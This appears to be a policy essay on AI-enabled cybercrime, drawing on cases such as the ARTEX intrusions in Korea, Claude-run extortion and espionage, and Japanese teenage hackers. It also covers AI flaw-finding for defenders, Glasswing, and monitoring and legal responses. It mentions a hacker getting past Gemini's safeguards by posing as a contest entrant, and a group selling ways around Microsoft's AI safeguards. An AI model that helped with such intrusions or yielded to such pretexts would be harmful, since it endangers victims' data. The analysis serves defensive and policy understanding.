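The man in this case had three years of paid practice at breaking into computers, as a penetration tester for a security company from 2019 to 2022, and had already breached about 30 organisations without ARTEX. Korean headlines still presented the case as proof that anyone can now hack. He had no degree in information technology, as 유 (2026) stresses in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, and he told investigators that he had learned from YouTube and blogs.

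The case therefore fits what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums, where AI mostly helped people who already had the skills. It is good evidence that AI can multiply the number of victims per attacker. The police described it as a case of AI turning beginners into attackers, but it is poor evidence for that.

The ring made little money from the extra break-ins. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, an average of about $7,000 each, and only one paid, handing over 300,000 won (about $230). The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) says that all 38 "suffered losses", but 박's fuller account describes them as the organisations that received demands. AI made it much easier for the ring to steal data but didn't help it get victims to pay for silence. The people whose records it stole were still harmed,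 whether or not anyone paid.

Police caught the man, but how they did it is only partly encouraging. One victim complained in June, and officers arrested five accomplices between July and September. In early October they caught a sixth, who had been giving instructions over Telegram. They then identified the alleged leader from records of the hacking and arrested him on 15 October, two days after the last of the 60 break-ins.

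So the investigation had begun almost three months before he adopted the AI tools, and he carried out two-thirds of his break-ins while police were arresting his associates. If he knew about the arrests, they did not deter him. His own arrest stopped him through incapacitation. Even when police catch an attacker who uses AI, he can do a lot of damage in the weeks between the complaint and the arrest.

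The ring's accomplices also gave the police a way to investigate it. Someone who replaced human partners with AI would leave fewer people for the police to arrest and question.

Only 15 of the victims, about one in six, had reported the crime. 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026) puts the arrest rate for hacking in South Korea at 22.8% from 2020 to 2025, with about 3,500 cases a year. If only one in six victims reports an attack, the rate falls to about 4% of all attacks. Third Way's estimate for the United States is far lower, at 0.05% of all incidents, but the two figures are not directly comparable because American complaints cover every kind of online crime and one arrest in Korea can solve many cases.

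### The attacks on Korean banks

ARTEX also appeared in attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. She calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said it was now possible to hack easily with AI "even without specialized skills".

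The hacks affected about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, according to Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The data from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which a fraudster could use to impersonate the bank convincingly.

The attacker carelessly left files in folders open to anyone on the internet, where researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found them. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings. The files included records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and some of the Claude Code sessions used models from companies other than Anthropic.

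The files showed that the attacker spoke Chinese and had no specific plan to make money. A skilled professional would be unlikely to leave such records exposed, so this attacker may fit the president's description better than the Seoul suspect did. But a skilled intruder can still be bad at hiding, and nobody has established what the attacker could do without AI. The attacker was still unidentified on 7 October.

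The lack of a plan also matters to the economic argument, because a low expected gain deters fewer people when an attack takes little effort. When an attack took weeks of skilled work, few people would attempt one without knowing what they wanted from it. If an agent does most of the work for a few dollars, someone can attack a bank out of curiosity and decide later what to do with the data.

ARTEX was also used outside South Korea. 박 reports that Microsoft linked it to Chinese hackers who had attacked hundreds of organisations around the world. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer hosts the program, but it kept spreading after its removal. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet, and that they first saw 90% of them after the removal.

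That number is a count of internet addresses, not criminals. One user can have several addresses, and some users may be penetration testers or curious programmers. Still, the pattern is similar to what happened with Mirai, whose code remained in circulation after its makers pleaded guilty.

### Other attacks run by AI agents

In August 2025 Anthropic published one of the most detailed early accounts of criminals using AI. In about a month, a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped choose which data to take and worked out how much each victim could afford. The criminal demanded more than $500,000 from some victims. Anthropic called the attacker sophisticated and announced no arrest.

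The same report included a better example of someone who lacked skill. A seller apparently based in Britain offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. The evidence for this is good because Anthropic could see the seller's requests to Claude. The number of victims is unknown, so the case shows that a beginner could make ransomware to sell, but not that the ransomware did much harm.

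In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes produced made-up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

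Outside experts questioned how much the spies had gained. Hughes and colleagues cite a critical article that highlighted the high failure rate, and they note that the group used AI to run common, freely available tools at a larger scale rather than to invent new methods. The operators presumably already had the skill to attack these targets by hand. Nobody has announced an arrest, and a government that sponsors spies is unlikely to hand them over.

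By autumn 2026 a similar approach was working for someone with no known link to a government. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, at a cost of $50 according to the headline. 유 (2026), in *웹사이트 1200곳 침입 시도한 AI 에이전트 포착*, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents tried to breach more than 1,200 sites. This appears to be the same campaign, in which case about one attempt in 12 succeeded.

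An 8% success rate is no obstacle when each attempt costs almost nothing, but it would have made the campaign unprofitable when each attempt took a day of skilled work. The campaign fits Carlini and colleagues' prediction that AI would make it cheap to adapt an attack to each victim.

Some attackers now divide the work among many AI agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers an analysis by the security company TrendAI of three campaigns that used AI, some of which were largely autonomous.

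### The teenagers arrested in Japan

Two cases in Japan are the best-known examples of young people using AI to commit computer crimes. In one, police announced in February 2025 that they had arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over unauthorised access to accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had a large collection of stolen usernames and passwords, and used a program written with help from ChatGPT to try them automatically. They used the accounts they got into to take out more than 100 phone lines, which they could sell.

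The boys depended more on stolen passwords than on AI. Criminals had been trying lists of passwords automatically for many years, and could buy or download programs to do it. ChatGPT may have saved the boys some time or helped them adapt the method to Rakuten's website, but they could probably have committed the crime without it.

In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the company behind Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. The attack may have exposed the data of about seven million members. He too had used ChatGPT to help with his program. But he was already skilled, as he had been teaching himself to program since primary school and had won a prize in a cybersecurity contest.

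*AI Hacking Incidents* rates AI use in both cases as only suspected. Teenagers also committed serious computer crimes long before AI, as Michael Calce did in 2000.

### Who was skilled, and who was arrested?

| Case | Skill before AI | Scale | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile | Unclear | More than 100 phone lines | Three |
| Kaikatsu Club | Prize-winning teenage programmer | Data of about 7 million people | One |
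| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Sophisticated, according to Anthropic | At least 17 organisations | None announced |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently low | Unknown | None announced |
| Chinese state-linked spying, 2025 | Presumably high | About 30 targets, few successes | None announced |
| Seoul data thefts | Three years of penetration testing | About 90 organisations | Seven suspects |
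| Korean banks | Unknown | At least 68,000 people | Attacker unidentified on 7 October 2026 |
| Website attacks for $50 | Unknown | More than 100 sites | None known |

The people arrested in these cases were all in the country they had attacked, where the local police could reach them. Criminals who attack foreigners can also be arrested if the police where they live act. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over romance scams that used altered video. The ring, based in Hong Kong, had taken about $46 million from victims across Asia, including in Taiwan, Singapore and India. It had hired graduates in digital media, so it too relied on people with relevant skills. The state-linked spies worked beyond the reach of their victims' police, and the attackers of the Korean banks and the 100 websites may have too. AI has not removed this limit on the police, and could make it matter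 more by letting people attack foreign companies whose language they do not speak.

It is also hard to tell from the table how many AI-assisted attackers are beginners. The public usually learns about an attacker's education and jobs only after an arrest, and an AI company can judge skill only from what a customer types. In the cases with good information, most attackers were already capable. The unidentified attackers could include many beginners, who matter most to the claim that a shortage of skill still limits computer crime.

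## Do defenders gain as much from the same AI tools?

Earlier dual-use tools such as SATAN let owners search their own systems for weaknesses, but many owners did not use these tools. AI makes the search far more powerful, so defenders can gain more from it but also have more weaknesses to fix.

### Why defenders could gain more

Owners can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it. Murphy and Stone cite Google, which used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before the faulty version came out. One fix also protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

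Defenders also benefit from the fact that a program has a limited number of flaws. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra spending by both sides helps attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attackers and the owner each find a share *x* of them independently, and the owner fixes a share *f* of those it finds. The number left for attackers to use is

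100 × *x* × (1 − *f* × *x*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the owner fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better tools help attackers at first. If the owner fixes everything, further improvements leave attackers with almost nothing, but if the owner fixes only half, attackers keep benefiting as the tools improve. Real software also gains new flaws as its code changes, so the owner has to keep searching.

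### Detection and deception

AI may also be better suited to detecting intrusions than to carrying them out. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, makes this argument in the journal International Security and summarises it for the website Lawfare in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026). An attacker has to use deception to get into a system unnoticed and make it do something its owner does not want, while a defender has to detect this. Generative AI is good at recognising and reproducing patterns but struggles to produce the original and cunning ideas that deception requires.

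Maschmeyer therefore expects AI to make attackers more efficient, so that they can make more attempts with the same effort, but not much more effective at getting into a chosen target and staying hidden. Defenders should become both more efficient and more effective. The difference should be greatest where the stakes are highest, because large organisations have more data for a detection system to analyse, and attacks on them need the most cunning.

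He tests the argument on three cases:

- Xbow, an AI system from a company of the same name, topped the rankings of HackerOne, a site where hackers report flaws, in mid-2025. It had submitted nearly 1,000, but many were basic.
- The Chinese spying campaign that used Claude in 2025 mostly failed, which Maschmeyer puts down to its well-known tools, since a well-equipped defender can recognise them.
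- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The hackers had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group had taken over 15 times as much without AI.

These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The public hears mainly about attacks that somebody detected, so the most deceptive ones would be missing. The amount of data stolen is also a poor measure of how effective an attack was, since one file can matter more than a million others.

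Maschmeyer's essay appeared on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model writes exploits well, which weakens his claim that AI is much less useful in the stages of an attack that follow the search for flaws. Its results weaken his claim about deception less, because the simulated networks it took over had no defenders to deceive.

Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to win at detection eventually. A company can watch everything on its own network, and an intruder who wants to steal or lock files has to do something visible. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But Maschmeyer's optimism is about large organisations defending themselves against governments. He expects ordinary cybercrime to get a major boost and to do the most harm to organisations that cannot afford advanced defences.

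### A fix takes longer than a discovery

AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than the steps needed to fix them. After someone reports a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it, then write, test and release a fix. Every customer then has to work out whether they use the affected version, check that the fix does not break anything, and install it.

AI can also write fixes for software flaws, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Few fixes succeeded, and some passed the tests without addressing the cause of the flaw. Six difficult cases cannot show how well AI fixes routine flaws, but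 they suggest that skilled engineers still have to check its work.

Releasing a fix also reveals where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old and new code and attack anyone who has not updated. This used to take enough skill that many attacks began only after a researcher published a working exploit. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who got GPT-4 to write an exploit by analysing the fix for a flaw in the programming language Erlang. One of the two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the flaws' published descriptions and the code's change history.

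A fix can also point attackers to similar flaws. In July 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Days later, Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that the fix did not cover.

Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's security researchers think attackers may now find it easier to use AI on published fixes than to search for unknown flaws. If so, the fixes protect customers who install them quickly but also help criminals attack those who haven't installed them yet.

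### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added more in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, in software they maintain or depend on. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

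Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by a few volunteers. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
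| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck found fewer fixes when it reviewed Anthropic's public ledger. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic's number better reflects how many flaws have a fix, but it is still only 12% of those reported.

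The dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers released about 200 more by November. These figures do not support the idea that fixing has stalled, although VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also counts just 15 new fixes in two months.

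The backlog has still grown. A copy of the dashboard in Openwall (2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes on 22 May. From then until November, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and fixed 532 more flaws, so the backlog grew from about 1,500 unfixed flaws to about 4,500.

Some of those reports describe no real danger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19, rated six as minor and had not yet decided on nine. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws it found as critical or high in severity, but maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. Each false or exaggerated report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

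VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen adds that the ledger leaves out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The public figures therefore omit the defenders with the most staff while including many with the least, so they probably understate how useful Glasswing was.

Defenders' head start was also short. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the usual four to seven months, attackers could expect an equivalent model between August and November 2026. By early November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

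### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 reached 100,222 by 13 November, more than twice the 48,150 recorded in 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 vulnerabilities with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck also found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% (Cornelißen, 2026).

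If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. For example, 1.4% of 48,150 flaws is 674, while 1.4% of 100,222 is 1,403.

The share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, so 1,403 would be 59% more.

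Even 1,403 may be too high. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, so reaching 1,403 by mid-November would take about two and a half times the monthly pace. That is possible, but the 1.4% may cover only the first half of the year.

In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that security researchers at Cisco Talos compared recorded flaws with a US government list of exploited ones. Google's own count of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 from January to August 2026, a 67% increase in the monthly average.

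| Count | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos | October 2026, against a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | +113% from first month to last | +67% per month, against 2025 |

Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives a higher figure from Google for the growth in exploitation, almost 100%. So exploitation has increased, but by most counts much less than discovery. It may still catch up, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

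So far, attackers have not exploited flaws found with AI unusually often. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws. Microsoft's monthly release of fixes covered 1,415 flaws in October 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited only one of them. In most of these cases, defenders found the flaw before attackers exploited it.

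### Would twice as many exploited flaws do twice the harm?

Each exploited flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against ten computers or ten million. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. A third of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count for early 2026 were in software for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. One more exploited flaw in a rarely used add-on does much less harm than one in Windows, and a second exploit for the same computers adds little harm.

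More exploited flaws give defenders more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a company has to fix 20 exploited flaws a year, and it fixes each one in time with probability *q*. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − *q*²⁰. If the number of flaws doubles, the chance rises to 1 − *q*⁴⁰.

| Chance of fixing each flaw in time | Chance of missing one, 20 flaws | Chance of missing one, 40 flaws |
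|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 33% |
| 95% | 64% | 87% |
| 80% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

If the number of exploited flaws doubled, a careful company's risk of having an opening would nearly double, but from a low level, while a careless company's risk would hardly change because it almost always had an opening already. The harm could therefore less than double. Harm could also increase without any new flaws if old ones became easier to attack.

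### How long attackers and defenders take

Attackers seem to be getting faster, though less than one widely used figure suggests. By Garrity's count, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that attacks within a month of publication did not become more common.

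| First evidence of attacks | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

In both periods, about 38% of the exploited flaws came under attack before publication or within a month of it. The median fell mainly because a smaller share were more than a year old. Attacks 1–31 days after publication rose, as we would expect if AI helps criminals learn from published fixes, but a fall in earlier attacks offset that rise.

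The security company Rapid7 found a much shorter time, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Such estimates depend heavily on which flaws a company tracks and what it counts as evidence of an attack.

Defenders are slow to fix flaws, whether or not attackers have exploited them. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to fix and other flaws 107 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data cover the two years to February 2026, so they predate most of the surge. New US government guidance recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days, about a thirtieth of the median time for exploited flaws.

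### Which defenders gain and which fall behind

Large software makers gain the most because they own the code, employ people who can fix it and often get the best models early. Their customers gain too if updates install automatically. Cisco Talos expects the surge in discovered vulnerabilities to level off once AI tools have searched old code, which would leave these companies with safer products than before.

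Open-source maintainers get free bug reports but don't have time to deal with them all. Since late October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because it was receiving so many. This saves work, but attackers can now read about those flaws before they are fixed.

Organisations with old systems and few security staff, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", are likely to fall behind. Only 40% of British businesses use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

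A large company can be in this group too. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July. Auditors had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems years earlier, but managers had not carried out the recommendations.

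AI could keep that inventory and might have found the forgotten application. But every company's systems are different, so each would have to pay to connect the AI to its own network. When a company writes its own software, no outside maker searches it for flaws. Some equipment also contains software that its owner cannot update. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Makers of industrial controls and network devices took weeks to supply a fix, and equipment whose maker had gone out of business never got one.

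Many of these organisations will spend more on security only after an attack. If attacks rise everywhere at once, they will all be trying to hire the same few specialists. Money alone would not protect them quickly either. Equifax had been trying to modernise its security for two years before the break-in and had still not met several of its main goals.

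## Can the law and AI companies still reach people who misuse AI?

Organisations that cannot fix their weaknesses in time depend more on somebody stopping the attacker. AI may make attackers easier to stop, because a person who asks a company's AI model for help may leave a record of every request, whereas running Metasploit on a laptop leaves no record with its developers. But AI also lets criminals commit more crimes, and police forces were already short of specialists.

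### What AI companies can see

Most people use hosted models, which run on a company's servers, so the company can scan every request. At the large American companies, software flags suspicious conversations and staff review some of them. The company can then close the account, warn the victims or inform the police. Police can also ask for the records, normally with a court's approval.

The records can be revealing, because users describe what they want in plain language. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known American warrant for a person's ChatGPT prompts. The suspect, who allegedly ran child-abuse websites, had told an undercover agent about his prompts. Investigators identified him from other things he had said, so the records only added evidence. Police rarely asked for such data at the time. OpenAI gave governments information from 132 accounts in the second half of 2024, when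 about 300 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Inexperienced offenders also make mistakes that a chatbot does not correct. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no background in IT, a suspended sentence for creating malicious software with the help of chatbots. Police had found the program on devices they seized while investigating him for something else. But careless offenders are not always arrested, as the attacks on the South Korean banks showed.

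### Bans are common and referrals are rare

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users, including hackers, scammers and propagandists, since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but this total covers every kind of violation, and most of the bans probably had nothing to do with hacking. Google has described disabling accounts linked to state hackers and criminals. One hacker had got past Gemini's safeguards by pretending to be in a hacking competition. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it was blocking about 1.6 million automated attempts an hour to open accounts.

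These disclosures contain much less about the police. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities after both the extortion campaign and the Chinese spying campaign of 2025. No company publishes the number of hackers it has reported. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Companies have no similar duty to report hacking, so they decide for themselves when to call the police.

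A ban is a weak form of incapacitation if the user can open another account. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it because they found no credible plan for an imminent attack. The user opened a second account and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police and says it would report the first account today. Seven families of victims have sued the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

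A lower threshold would also send the police many more false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 of a company's billion users is planning a serious crime, and the company's software flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag about a million, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. Staff would have to discard nearly all of the flags before the police could investigate the rest.

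Lawsuits may change how closely companies watch their users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a California case in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. If courts hold companies liable for ignoring warnings, companies will report more. But if they are liable only for what they knew, they also have a reason to monitor users less closely.

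### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft's suit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the best public example of an AI company pursuing people who misused its service. The group collected passwords and access keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed, used them to get into the company's AI service, and sold access along with instructions for bypassing the safeguards. Buyers made thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

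In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a court in Virginia, which let it seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began to blame one another, some by writing to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

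The case shows that a company with good records and expensive lawyers can identify people who try to hide. But it took months, and the defendants were spread across countries with very different attitudes to American requests. Monitoring also works less well when accounts are stolen, because the records lead first to the account's owner, who is another victim. Banning the account cuts off that customer, while the thief moves on to another stolen key.

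### Models that nobody monitors

An open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer sends no records to anyone. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier considers instructing AI models to report malicious requests to the authorities. He rejects this as a lasting solution because local models will not report them, and thinks it could help for "a few months at best".

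His estimate is close to AISI's finding that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. But criminals have not switched to open-weight models as soon as they could. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mostly adopted mainstream AI products instead of tools made for crime. Convenience is one likely reason. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary laptop, so many people use them through a hosting company, which may also keep records. Those records are of little use to the victim's police if the host is in a country that does not cooperate.

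Monitoring therefore works best on people who are careless or new to crime, much as the British booter adverts may have worked best on teenagers. The people who avoid monitoring are likely to be more capable. Avoiding it will get easier as open-weight models become easier to run.

### More crimes for the same investigators

If the police solve the same number of cases while crime grows tenfold, the chance of arrest for each crime falls by 90%. The effect on each criminal depends on who commits the additional crimes. The table starts from Third Way's figure of 0.3% and uses the earlier formula for repeated offences.

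| | Chance of arrest per crime | Crimes per offender | Chance of arrest per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 0.3% | 100 | 26% |
| Same offenders, ten times as many crimes each | 0.03% | 1,000 | 26% |
| Ten times as many offenders | 0.03% | 100 | 3% |

If existing criminals commit ten times as many crimes, each runs the same risk of arrest as before but can earn ten times as much, and harms ten times as many people before any arrest. The Seoul data thefts are an example. If the increase comes from newcomers, most of them can expect never to be caught. The evidence so far is mainly of AI helping people who were already capable, so each offender's risk of arrest has probably fallen less than the growing caseload suggests.

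The calculation assumes that investigators do not become more productive. They can also use AI, for example to search seized devices or link cases to the same suspect, but they would have to become ten times as productive to keep up with a tenfold increase.

### Heavier penalties and new offences

Several governments have changed their criminal laws in response to AI. Some of the changes lengthen sentences for existing crimes when the offender used AI, while others ban acts that were previously legal or hard to prosecute.

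An Italian law of September 2025 allows courts to increase the sentence for any crime by up to a third if AI was an insidious means of committing it, hindered the victim's defence or made the consequences worse. The law also punishes harmful deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of a person) with one to five years in prison. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025. It would double the maximum fine for bank fraud to $2 million if the offender used AI, and make impersonating a federal official with AI a specific crime.

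Longer prison sentences are unlikely to deter many people while arrests are rare, since research finds that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In the hypothetical attack used earlier, with AI labour costing $100, the expected profit is $4,300 after allowing for a 0.3% chance of a penalty worth $200,000. Raising the penalty by a third reduces the expected profit to $4,100. The penalty would have to be about eight times as large to make the attack unprofitable.

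Heavier sentences for using AI also require prosecutors to prove that the offender used it, which may be hard if the model ran on a computer they never found. Once most office work involves AI, most fraud will too, and the extra penalty will amount to a longer sentence for fraud.

New offences are more useful where they close a gap in the law, like the one that let Onel de Guzman escape prosecution for the ILOVEYOU worm. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Websites must remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps the victim even if nobody identifies the offender. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing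 or supplying AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. This offence is easier to define than one covering hacking tools, because these programs have no legitimate use.

### Who should carry the burden?

When criminals are hard to reach, lawmakers can put duties on AI companies, which are easier to reach. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose relying heavily on this approach. They object to restrictions on what AI companies may release because the burden falls on the people who built a tool rather than those who used it to do harm, and because the public loses the tool's legitimate uses.

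Kapoor and Narayanan add that such restrictions would not hold. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to go further, by licensing models, restricting open-weight releases and perhaps limiting where researchers can move. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with earlier attempts to restrict information. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have banned all bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly aided a crime.

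They propose instead to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. They point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been free to download and far faster than people at finding flaws, but they became mainly a defensive tool.

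This is a strong case against relying on secrecy, but resilience depends on the organisations that have been slowest to protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience because it takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so they do not reject every duty on developers.

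The argument for placing legal duties on AI developers is older than modern AI. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued that internet companies should be partly liable for malicious code that passes through their networks. They reasoned that the people who write the code are often beyond the law's reach or too poor to pay damages, while the companies can detect it and cut off the source. The same reasoning applies to companies that host AI models, because they can see users' requests, but it applies poorly to open-weight models.

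The effect of a duty on developers depends on what blocked criminals do next. If better safeguards stop 500 crimes on hosted models but offenders commit 300 of them anyway with an open-weight model, the safeguards have prevented 200. The forum evidence suggests that many beginners give up when a mainstream model refuses. Professionals are more likely to switch to another model.

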